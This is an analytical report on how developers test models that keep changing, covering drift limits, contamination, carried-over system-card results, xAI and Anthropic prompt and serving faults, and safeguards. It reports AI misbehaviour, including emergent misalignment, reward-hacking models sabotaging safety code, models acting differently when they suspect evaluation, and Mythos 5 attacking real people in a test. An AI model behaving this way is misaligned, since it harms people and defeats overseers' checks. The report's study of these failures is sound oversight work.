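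A false alarm does little harm if the software discards the checkpoint and keeps using the current one for another five hours. It does more harm if someone has to investigate, and people who have investigated many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

The developer could use a stricter threshold by dividing the 5% among the 34 tests. Each test would then have a false-alarm rate of about 0.15%, and the weekly chance of a false alarm would return to about 5%, but detecting the same drop as reliably would take about twice as many tasks. The developer could instead repeat a failed test with fresh tasks and block the checkpoint only if it fails again. This reduces the weekly chance of a false alarm to about 8%, but if each test catches 80% of real drops, requiring both to fail catches only 64%.

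Repeated testing can also let bad versions through. Suppose a fault in the training data makes every new checkpoint worse, but each still has a 20% chance of passing. After five attempts, which take about a day, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%. Developers should stop the loop after a few failures in a row and look for the cause, rather than wait for a checkpoint that passes.

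### A test that decides every release

A test gradually becomes less useful as a measure when a developer uses it to choose what to release. If a developer tests 34 equally good checkpoints on 500 tasks and picks the one with the highest score, luck will make that score about 4.5 points too high on average. Cursor's loop uses a pass mark instead of picking the highest scorer, which makes this effect smaller. But engineers also change the training when checkpoints fail, and over hundreds of rounds these changes can fit the model to the test, even if the model is never trained on a test question.

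Models sometimes see test material during training. OpenAI published a coding test called SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers across the industry used it to report progress. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that by February 2026, test material had leaked into training data and some of the tasks were flawed, so OpenAI stopped using the test.

Cursor designed its own benchmark, CursorBench, to avoid this. In March 2026 its technical report described the benchmark as "completely avoiding train-set contamination" because the tasks came from private sessions, not public code. In July, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* admitted that an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase had accidentally been included in the model's training data. The company could not tell how much this had raised the model's CursorBench score, so it left the score out of the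 announcement and removed the data from training for future models. Cursor was open about the mistake, but its earlier claim now looks too confident. Live training creates a similar risk because both the benchmark and the training data come from people's sessions in Cursor, so the company has to keep the engineers' test sessions out of the training data.

A held-out test is one the developer doesn't use for routine decisions. It might run 12 times a year, while the main suite runs about 1,750 times. If the model keeps improving on the main suite but not on the held-out test, the main suite has probably stopped measuring real quality. Each use of the held-out test makes it slightly less reliable, especially if engineers change the training in response. The test also doesn't help if a model behaves differently whenever it detects an artificial environment. Cursor's research lead for Composer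 2 says this sometimes happens in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

Cursor regularly rotates the tasks in CursorBench, replacing old ones with new ones. This makes leaked answers less useful, but it also means that new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Composer 2 scored 61.3 in the March report and 52.2 on version 3.1. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on version 4.0 and 48.6% on version 4.1. Read as a single series, these scores would suggest that Composer 2 got much worse and Grok 4.7 slightly better. If Cursor had also retrained Composer 2 between the two tests, outsiders could not tell how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the test.

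A developer that rotates its tests therefore has to run the reference version on the new tasks too, so it must keep that version's weights and a working copy of its scaffold. Tests of severe misuse are harder to rotate. Cursor's engineers produce new coding tasks in their normal work, but only a small number of experts can write good questions about biological weapons.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

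One reason to add safety tests to every round is that training on ordinary coding data can weaken a model's refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports experiments with two small models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, that had learned to refuse harmful requests. Attacks on them succeeded more often after fine-tuning on harmless school maths problems, film reviews or code. Adding some harmful examples made the problem worse. The paper treats the loss as a case of forgetting, and adapts methods that help neural networks keep old skills while they learn new ones.

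*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises research that supports the same conclusion. As few as ten malicious examples can undermine a model's safety training. One theory is that language models are elastic, meaning they tend to return to the behaviour they learned from their first, very large body of text. If so, updates would reduce refusals more often than they increased them, and small losses would accumulate faster than if the changes were random.

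This evidence is indirect. LLaMA-2 and Mistral are old 7-billion-weight models that learned from fixed datasets, whereas Composer 2 has about a trillion weights and the loop trains it on live reactions. Still, the experiments are a reason to check whether a coding model's refusals survive hundreds of updates rather than assume they will.

### Limits on drift

The drift limits that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed require a measure of how far a deployed model has moved from its assessed version, and choosing one is difficult. Test scores reflect only what the tests cover. A developer could compare the weights directly, but the size of a change in the weights may be a poor guide to how much it matters.

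Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two versions assign to the same answers:

D = Σ p(new) × ln[p(new) ÷ p(old)].

The sum covers all possible answers, and D is zero if the versions agree exactly. Suppose the assessed version refuses a certain harmful request 99% of the time and the new version 90% of the time. Then D is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.14. Now suppose the assessed version starts half its friendly replies with "Sure" and half with "Of course", and the new one uses "Sure" 76% of the time. D is again about 0.14, although this change is trivial, whereas the first made the model ten times as likely to help with something harmful.

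Cursor already uses this divergence in training Composer 2, to limit how much the model changes. According to its technical report, one common way of estimating the divergence becomes extremely noisy when two versions are far apart, so the company uses a different estimate. A regulator who wanted to set a drift limit would have to specify how to estimate the divergence and which prompts to use when comparing versions.

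It is also unclear where the limit should be. Some research summarised in the 2026 paper describes a "safety basin", a region of possible weights in which a model stays safe, with an abrupt collapse in safety at its edge. A model that had drifted most of the way to the edge could therefore pass its safety tests as easily as on the first day, so a limit based on its good results so far might be too generous. For these reasons, distance seems more useful as a trigger for testing than as proof that a model is still safe.

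### Checking the mechanism

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares an ordinary evaluation to a driving test, in which an examiner watches how the car behaves on the road. If the engine rebuilt itself after the test, it would be useful to check directly that the brakes are still connected to the wheels. In a language model, the brakes correspond to the internal features that produce refusals.

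If researchers knew, say, the 50 features behind refusals, they could check those 50 instead of sampling from an endless range of requests. The check could run on every batch of updates. It might also give early warning, because a mechanism could weaken considerably before the model started failing behavioural tests.

All of this depends on tools that don't exist yet. Current methods for studying a model's internals map a fixed network, and the initiative knows of no mature way to follow a feature through a million updates. The list of 50 features could also be incomplete, or the model could learn a way around the features while they remained intact. If a developer used the check to decide every release, it would become less reliable with repeated use, as any other test would.

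A more radical proposal is to build models in two parts, with the safety behaviour in a stable part that live training cannot change. But Cursor's loop adjusts all the weights in every round. Detailed update logs, which the initiative suggests, need less new science. If Cursor kept each checkpoint with a record of the data and rewards that produced it, engineers who discovered a fault could at least find the update in which it first appeared.

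## System cards: testing one checkpoint and shipping another

Cursor tests the checkpoint it ships. OpenAI only partly did so with o1, a reasoning model it released in December 2024. The details are in the model's system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and their results.

The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) lists two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. OpenAI ran its tests for severe risks on the near-final checkpoint, and outside experts probed it for weaknesses. OpenAI then trained the model further, which made it better at following instructions and producing the requested format. The company used the release version for its standard safety tests, multilingual tests and checks on the model's written reasoning.

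OpenAI didn't repeat the severe-risk tests. "We determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable for these improvements," it wrote. Its reasons were that the new training was incremental and the base model was the same. This judgement mattered because OpenAI's rules allowed it to deploy only models it rated medium risk or lower once safeguards were in place.

The blogger Mowshowitz complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the card's tests were largely not run on o1. He also thought the severe-risk scores were too low to be believable, even for a weaker earlier checkpoint.

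OpenAI soon reused fewer results from earlier checkpoints. For o3-mini, a smaller model that followed in January 2025, it reused only those from the expert attacks and two persuasion tests with human participants, and ran everything else on the launched checkpoint. This split is sensible because people can't repeat weeks of work overnight the way they can rerun an automated test.

### Which versions outsiders tested in 2026

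Anthropic now tests the final version by default. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products with identical weights. Fable is for everyone and blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted customers. Unless otherwise noted, the card's results come from the final snapshots of Fable or Mythos.

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It gave outside evaluators different versions of the model, some trained to avoid harmful answers and some not. Testing an unreleased version without safeguards can be useful because it refuses less often, which gives a better measure of what the model can do and how dangerous it would be if the safeguards failed. But the results are of little use for predicting how often the released model will refuse.

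Anthropic announced its next release in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 the same day, but its observations were from 23 September, 47 days earlier. Elsewhere METR calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early". It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR referred readers to a newer assessment, based on much more internal information, for its broader view of how far Anthropic had automated AI research.

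OpenAI has also added a check before the release gate. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Employees often work with checkpoints that are never released to the public, and testing the final version comes too late to protect against those. Such checks can be short. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card for Anthropic's earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 24-hour window for alignment testing before internal use.

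### The argument for carrying results over

The reasoning behind the o1 decision has three premises:

1. Tests showed that the old version was safe enough.
2. The change since then was small.
3. Small changes have small effects on safety.

The conclusion is that the new version is also safe enough. Whether this reasoning works matters because regulators rely on similar reasoning, as in the European code's category of "similarly safe or safer" models.

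Even if all three premises are true, the old version also needs some room to spare. Suppose a developer won't release a model that completes more than 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and that a small update can add at most 3 points. A version that scored 10% can take the update without a new test. A version that scored 18% can't. If r is the old result and d is the largest plausible effect of the change, the argument needs

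r + d < limit.

After several updates d has to cover all of them together, for the same reason that Composer's half-point losses could add up.

The first premise is often less certain than a table of results suggests. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. Without such a limit, nobody knows how much margin remains.

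A developer can also change its mind about the old version. In September Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. (A misaligned model pursues aims or uses methods that its developer didn't intend.) Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating of "low", as set out in the company's August risk report. Relying on an earlier report is a reasonable way to avoid rewriting a long analysis for every model, but any mistake in the August report would carry over to the assessments of later models.

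The second premise needs a measure of how much the model's behaviour changed. OpenAI called the o1 training incremental, but that describes the training rather than its effect on behaviour. Checkpoints with the same product name can also differ in capability. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. A month after the launch of Mythos Preview, the institute tested a newer checkpoint with the same name. This checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate, but anyone who still relied on the launch results would have underestimated the model.

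### A small amount of training with broad effects

Researchers knew by 2023 that the third premise could fail for refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples can undermine a model's refusals. Doing this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used commercial model, cost less than $0.20.

In that experiment, the researchers trained the model to comply with harmful requests, and it did. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) report a stranger result in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. Then they asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

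On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For example, it argued that AI should enslave humans, or suggested something dangerous to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model, showed a weaker effect, at about 5% on the eight questions.

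Training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of secure code did not make it misaligned. Neither did training it on the same insecure code when the user said it was for a computer security class. Without that explanation, the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly sabotage a user's program, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

A light evaluation could have caught this if it asked the right questions. At a rate of 6%, by the rule of three, about 50 answers would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. But the model still refused most plainly harmful requests, so a developer that only measured refusals might have noticed very little. In another version of the experiment, the model wrote insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. It gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without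 it, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have had almost no chance of finding the problem.

Later studies produced the effect with other data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights.

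*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), from Anthropic, is the follow-up closest to normal product development. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real Anthropic training environments where those cheats worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in ways nobody had trained it to be. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks. A developer that reran only its chat tests after such an update would have concluded the model was fine.

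### Most updates are not like these

However, Betley and colleagues chose harmful data on purpose, and their secure-code comparison is much closer to what a developer normally does. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025), by OpenAI researchers, found that the effect appeared only when a large part of the training data was bad, between 25% and 75% depending on the subject. A few hundred good examples were enough to reverse it. Training o1 to follow formatting instructions was probably harmless, and OpenAI was probably right to keep the old results.

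The reply supports a weaker premise, that small changes usually have small effects. How far that helps depends on the number of updates. Suppose one update in 100 has a large, unexpected effect on safety. The figure is invented, but it would fit the view that most updates are harmless. A developer that ships 50 updates a year then has a

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

chance of at least one bad surprise in the year. At Composer's top speed, of about 1,750 checkpoints a year, there would be 17 or 18.

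Harmless data isn't always harmless to safety, either, as the experiments in *Unforgotten Safety* showed.

For evidence from normal product development, system cards are the best public source. Opus 5.5 was an upgrade to Claude Opus 5, intended to improve coding, computer use and professional work. Anthropic's safety results for it were mostly similar to the old ones, with some movement in both directions:

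| What Anthropic tested | Opus 5.5 compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | Slightly worse, mainly on illegal substances |
| Long conversations about biological weapons | Better |
| Long conversations about surveillance or influence operations | Worse |
| Child safety and mental health | About the same |
| Election integrity | Slightly lower, within the margin of error |
| Even-handedness on political questions | Slightly better |

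When run as a coding and computer-use agent without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

Mythos 5.1 came out 12 weeks after Mythos 5, and its results were mixed too. It answered single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's automated alignment audit, but was less honest under pressure. In OpenAI's live data, the rates of several kinds of prohibited content also changed noticeably in the releases that Williams and colleagues studied.

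These changes are less dramatic than the one Betley and colleagues produced, but they are large enough to matter to a developer that is close to one of its limits. The pattern would also be hard to predict from a description of the upgrade, since better coding is no obvious reason for a model to become safer in conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance.

These were numbered releases, which probably involved much more training than o1 received between its two checkpoints. Developers mostly publish safety scores for numbered releases rather than the small updates in between, so there is the least evidence about the updates for which developers are most likely to rely on old results.

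An early checkpoint can also look worse than the released model. Mythos Preview sometimes broke rules while its internal activity suggested that it represented the action as wrong. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, this seems to have happened only in earlier versions, and the final one behaved better. Someone who tested only an early version would have reported a fault that users probably never encountered.

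Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, worries about a long run of modest changes. The card for Mythos 5.2 presents its alignment risk assessment as a "delta", an account of what has changed since the last one. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons, and thinks this one step is unlikely to have been decisive. He is less sure that the method would give warning before a model does cross the threshold.

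### Outside testers have little time

Outsiders could check whether old results still apply, but they rarely get much time to do so. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, half the minimum that is appropriate for a full assessment under the European Commission's code. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mostly on what Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR worked without pay and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

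This arrangement is useful because Anthropic knows far more about its models than an outsider could find out in two weeks, and METR can compare Anthropic's claims with the test results. But METR can't independently confirm most of those 212 scores in that time, or repeat the exercise for every snapshot.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hidden goals, received two early checkpoints in late January 2026, less than two weeks before the release. Its first tests found no severe misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it would need substantial new experiments to learn much about the model's alignment, and that these would take a long time, so it gave no formal assessment. The card warns against treating Apollo's work as evidence either way.

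Testers who start early get more time but a less finished model, while those who wait for the final version have to hurry unless the developer delays the release. A developer could reduce the problem by giving outsiders an early checkpoint for the slow work, then a few days with the final model to repeat the tests most likely to show a difference. Matching results would be much stronger evidence that the other early findings apply to the final model than a judgement that the training in between was incremental. The developer would have to agree in advance to postpone the release if the results differ.

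### Models that suspect a test

Repeating a test helps only if the model behaves during the test as it would in real use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A simple model shows why this is a problem for comparisons between checkpoints. Let p be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and s the share of test cases in which it suspects one. In the worst case it behaves perfectly whenever it is suspicious, so the tester sees a rate of

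(1 − s) × p.

Suppose p is 10% for both the old version and the new one. If the old version suspects a test half the time, the tester measures 5%. If the new version suspects a test 96% of the time, the tester measures 0.4%. The new version appears more than twelve times safer, although both would behave the same with real users.

A model can consider that it is in a test without acting on the thought, so 96% is too high a value for s. Anthropic's audits provide a stricter measure: an AI investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a second model scores the link between suspicion and behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that suspicion shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the worst case,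 the rise from 32% to 43% would by itself reduce the measured rate of misbehaviour by about 16%.

As cheema complains, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The suspicion could make the behaviour better or worse. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions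 a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which covers the same incident, reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 but disagreed on whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. If two well-equipped testers can't settle this for one well-studied scenario, a better score on a routine safety test is weak evidence that an update made a model safer.

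A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less for tests of ability, at least while models are trying to do well. A model that completes a cyberattack in a simulation can do it, whatever it believes about the setting. For tests of behaviour, developers could measure suspicion alongside every safety score and distrust any improvement that comes with more suspicion. They could also use material that looks less like a test, such as the real conversations that Williams and colleagues replayed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends relying more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation after release, while keeping pre-release tests.

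## Grok and Claude: faults from changes outside the weights

A developer can test the exact checkpoint it ships and still release a faulty product, because the fault may come from the prompt, a setting or the serving software. Between February 2025 and April 2026, xAI (now SpaceXAI) reported three such faults with Grok, and Anthropic reported six with Claude.

### Two bad prompts at xAI

xAI runs a Grok bot on X, Musk's social network, that replies when someone mentions it in a post. On 14 May 2025 the bot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. VentureBeat reprinted xAI's explanation. At about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had edited the bot's system prompt without permission, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for prompt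 changes, but this person got around it.

The replies were public, so users noticed quickly. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, though xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor the bot's answers around the clock. xAI had already blamed a rogue employee's prompt edit in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

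The July fault began at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when xAI updated code that prepares the model's input and accidentally added a set of old instructions to the prompt. The bot posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), 16 hours passed between the update and the shutdown. Staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, but the bot stayed on until about 3 p.m.

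xAI's engineers found the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of the prompt and seeing what changes. They blamed three lines. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. With these instructions, the bot echoed whatever extremist views were already in a thread. xAI deleted the lines, tested the bot on simulations of the same threads, and said it had added monitoring and pre-release checks.

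xAI's promises from May were poorly suited to this fault. The company had promised to review employees' edits, but nobody intended to edit the prompt in July. It had also promised to publish its prompts, but Willison (2025) pointed out that the published versions did not contain the instructions xAI blamed. Willison later urged xAI to update the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

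He also passed on an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt edit could explain so much. Bicking argued that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI must have been laxer about safety in the model itself. Bicking offered no test results, but his point is good. The damage a bad prompt can do depends on the weights, and a developer can measure it before release by testing the model with deliberately bad prompts.

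### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip and also sells it through other companies' clouds. In August and September 2025, three faults in its serving software overlapped. InfoQ (2025) describes them:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's chips corrupted some answers. It affected two Opus models from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Someone who wrote in English might find Thai characters in the reply.
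- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, interfered with how Claude chose its next token. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Some users suspected Anthropic of saving money by giving them a worse model at busy times. The company denied this and blamed only the bugs. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the bugs right away, and that it took numerous user complaints to find them. The complaints were confusing because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms.

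Arithmetic explains part of the delay. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's report, the routing error affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on 5 August. Suppose that Claude normally passes 70% of a test suite and fails every task that goes to the wrong server. The score would then drop by

0.8% × 70 ≈ 0.6 points,

and by the formula for A/B tests, detecting that drop would take about 106,000 tasks per version. At 16% the score would drop by 11 points, and about 280 tasks would be enough. The real effect per request was presumably milder, which would make both numbers larger. And the test requests have to go through the same routing as customers' requests. An evaluator with a private copy of the weights would never see the fault.

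### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. None affected the API, the service through which outside programs use the model, so an evaluator who tested Claude there would have found nothing wrong.

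The first was a deliberate choice. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because responses at high effort sometimes took so long that the screen appeared frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users disliked the result, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Fortune (2026) reported that some paying customers of related products could not change the setting. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

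The second was a bug in a change Anthropic shipped on 26 March. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so it has a record of why it made an edit. The change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and employees' own use of the product did not catch the bug. It only appeared in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a benchmark that runs each task without a break, as most do, would not normally trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from staff. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

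The third was an instruction, added to Claude's system prompt on 16 April, to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless a task needed more detail, at most 100 words in the final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. When Anthropic later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop, so the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. If that means three percentage points from a score of around 70%, detecting the drop reliably takes about 3,800 tasks per version.

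### Why these edits skip the gate

Release checks usually run on a new checkpoint, and a prompt edit doesn't produce one. An engineer can edit a prompt in minutes, at almost no cost, and undo the change just as fast. The people who make these edits often work on the product and have goals such as shorter waits or less wordy answers.

Prompt edits are valuable because they can address faults quickly. OpenAI's first remedy for GPT-4o's flattery was a prompt edit. A week after the MechaHitler episode, xAI used prompt edits to fix two more faults. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk had said (Willison (2025), in *xAI*, quotes the company's notice). All these faults would have lasted longer if every edit had required a four-week assessment.

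But a bad edit can be reversed only after someone notices the problem. That took hours on X, where everyone can read Grok's replies, and weeks in Claude Code, where each user sees only their own sessions. A prompt edit that made a model more willing to help with a weapon might go unnoticed for longer, since the person who benefits has no reason to complain.

Company policy doesn't clearly settle who should check these edits. xAI's current safety framework (xAI, 2026) lists events that may lead to a new evaluation, including an updated model, a serious incident, and reason to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has materially changed. A system prompt edit could fall under the last of these, but the framework doesn't list such edits, and someone would first have to decide that the edit was material.

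### A system prompt as a safeguard against weapons

xAI's own safety documents show why this matters beyond rude or lazy answers. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published six weeks after the July incident, describes a policy of refusing requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm. The company put this policy in the system prompt and found that doing so "greatly reduces" the rate at which Grok answers harmful requests.

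For biological and chemical weapons, xAI also had filters that blocked dangerous requests whatever the system prompt said. It had no such filter for radiological and nuclear weapons, where it listed the system prompt as an additional layer of defence. It considered that risk low because governments restrict the information and the materials. For cyberattacks, it relied on the refusal policy, which it enforced through training and the system prompt. An accident like the one in July could therefore have weakened a safeguard against hacking without any change to the model's weights.

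It is hard to say how much protection Grok 4 would lose without the prompt, because xAI published no figure for that case. With its safeguards in place, the model answered 0% of the harmful test requests. But xAI admitted in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that a settings error had limited earlier refusal tests to English, so the 0% applies only to English requests. When tested in all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7%.

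xAI had almost no room for a prompt edit that made Grok less honest. xAI (2025) set a release limit requiring a model to lie on fewer than half the questions in MASK, a test that pressures models to lie. The company's main safeguard for Grok 4 was an instruction in the system prompt to be honest, and the model lied 43% of the time. Grok 4.1, tested with its production prompt and some extra honesty training, lied 49% of the time when it reasoned before answering. MASK has 1,000 questions, so the margin of error is about three points, and xAI couldn't be sure that this version met the limit even with the prompt unchanged. The company has since stopped counting obvious role-play as lying, and Grok 4.6 scored 1.9%.

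xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) still lists system prompts among the safeguards against weapons of mass destruction. The company has added safeguards specific to cyberattacks, but it applies its filters only on some of the surfaces where people use the model.

### What a setting can do to a capability score

Inference compute is the easiest part of the configuration to study alone, because a tester can change the effort setting and nothing else. The Grok 4.6 results include four tests run at both high and extra high effort. They also include Grok 4.5 at high effort, so readers can compare the effect of a higher setting with the effect of a new model.

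| Test | New model, same effort (Grok 4.5 to 4.6) | Same model, more effort (high to extra high) |
|---|---|---|
| EEBench (electronics and chip design) | 50.9% to 53.0% | 53.0% to 60.0% |
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 54.0% to 65.9% | 65.9% to 67.0% |
| CursorBench 3.2 (work in a code editor) | 66.7% to 69.9% | 69.9% to 70.8% |
| CADBench (computer-aided design) | 83.7% to 87.8% | 87.8% to 88.4% |

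On three of the tests, the new model mattered much more than the effort setting. On EEBench, the setting added 7 points and the new model added 2. Nobody could have predicted this from the other three results, which is a problem for assessing dangerous capabilities because xAI reported Grok 4.6's hacking and virology scores at high effort, not extra high.

The effect of tools and scaffolds is harder to isolate. Grok 4 scored 60% on a virology test through the API and 71% in the web app, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI didn't explain the gap. The app may have given the model different tools or instructions, although the model scored slightly lower in the app than through the API on another biology test. For Grok 4.6, some testers used SpaceXAI's own coding agent and others used their own scaffolds, and in several comparisons each rival model ran in its maker's scaffold. These scores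 measure the model and scaffold together, so they can become out of date when the scaffold is rebuilt.

Settings can change safety results too. In a test of agents, the version of xAI's Grok 4.1 that reasons before it answers complied with 14% of malicious tasks, while the version that doesn't complied with 4%.

### Treating a prompt like code

Software companies already manage risky edits by recording every version, having a second person review each change, running automated tests and releasing in stages. Anthropic adopted much of this for Claude Code's system prompt after April. It now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model on every prompt change, and keeps testing what individual lines do. Changes that might make the model less capable also get a longer trial and a gradual rollout. More employees are to use the exact version that customers have. These measures concern product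 quality, and Anthropic's announcement mentions no tests of refusals. Adding such tests would be a small step, since the systems to run them already exist.

Removing each line of a 40-line prompt in turn takes 41 runs, including one with the full prompt. At the price of Composer's benchmark, running a suite of 500 tasks costs $275, so the whole test has a modest cost of about $11,000. This method can find a line that does harm only in combination with others, because the others stay in place. But it can miss two lines that each cause the same harm, because removing either one leaves the other.

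Review and testing would not have stopped the July fault if the engineers had tested the prompt they thought they were using. To catch such a fault, the server could calculate a fingerprint of the fixed instructions just before they reach the model. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if any character in the text changes. If it didn't match the approved version's fingerprint, the bot would not reply. This check takes almost no computation and would probably have caught both the unauthorised edit in May and the stray instructions in July. It would not have caught Anthropic's serving faults, because the prompt was correct in those cases.

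### Scaffolds the maker never sees

All of this assumes that the model's developer also controls the prompt and the scaffold, which is often not the case. SpaceXAI sells Grok 4.6 through its API and outside gateways such as OpenRouter, Cloudflare and Snowflake. Business customers write their own prompts and connect their own tools, and a developer can hardly test scaffolds that customers haven't built yet.

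A developer can at least avoid relying on customers' prompts for safety. xAI put a fixed reminder of its safety policy before every API customer's prompt to Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model (xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025)). It also tested Grok 4 with hostile system prompts, and the model answered only 1% of harmful requests, at least in English. Filters on the developer's own servers are more reliable because they work whatever the customer writes.

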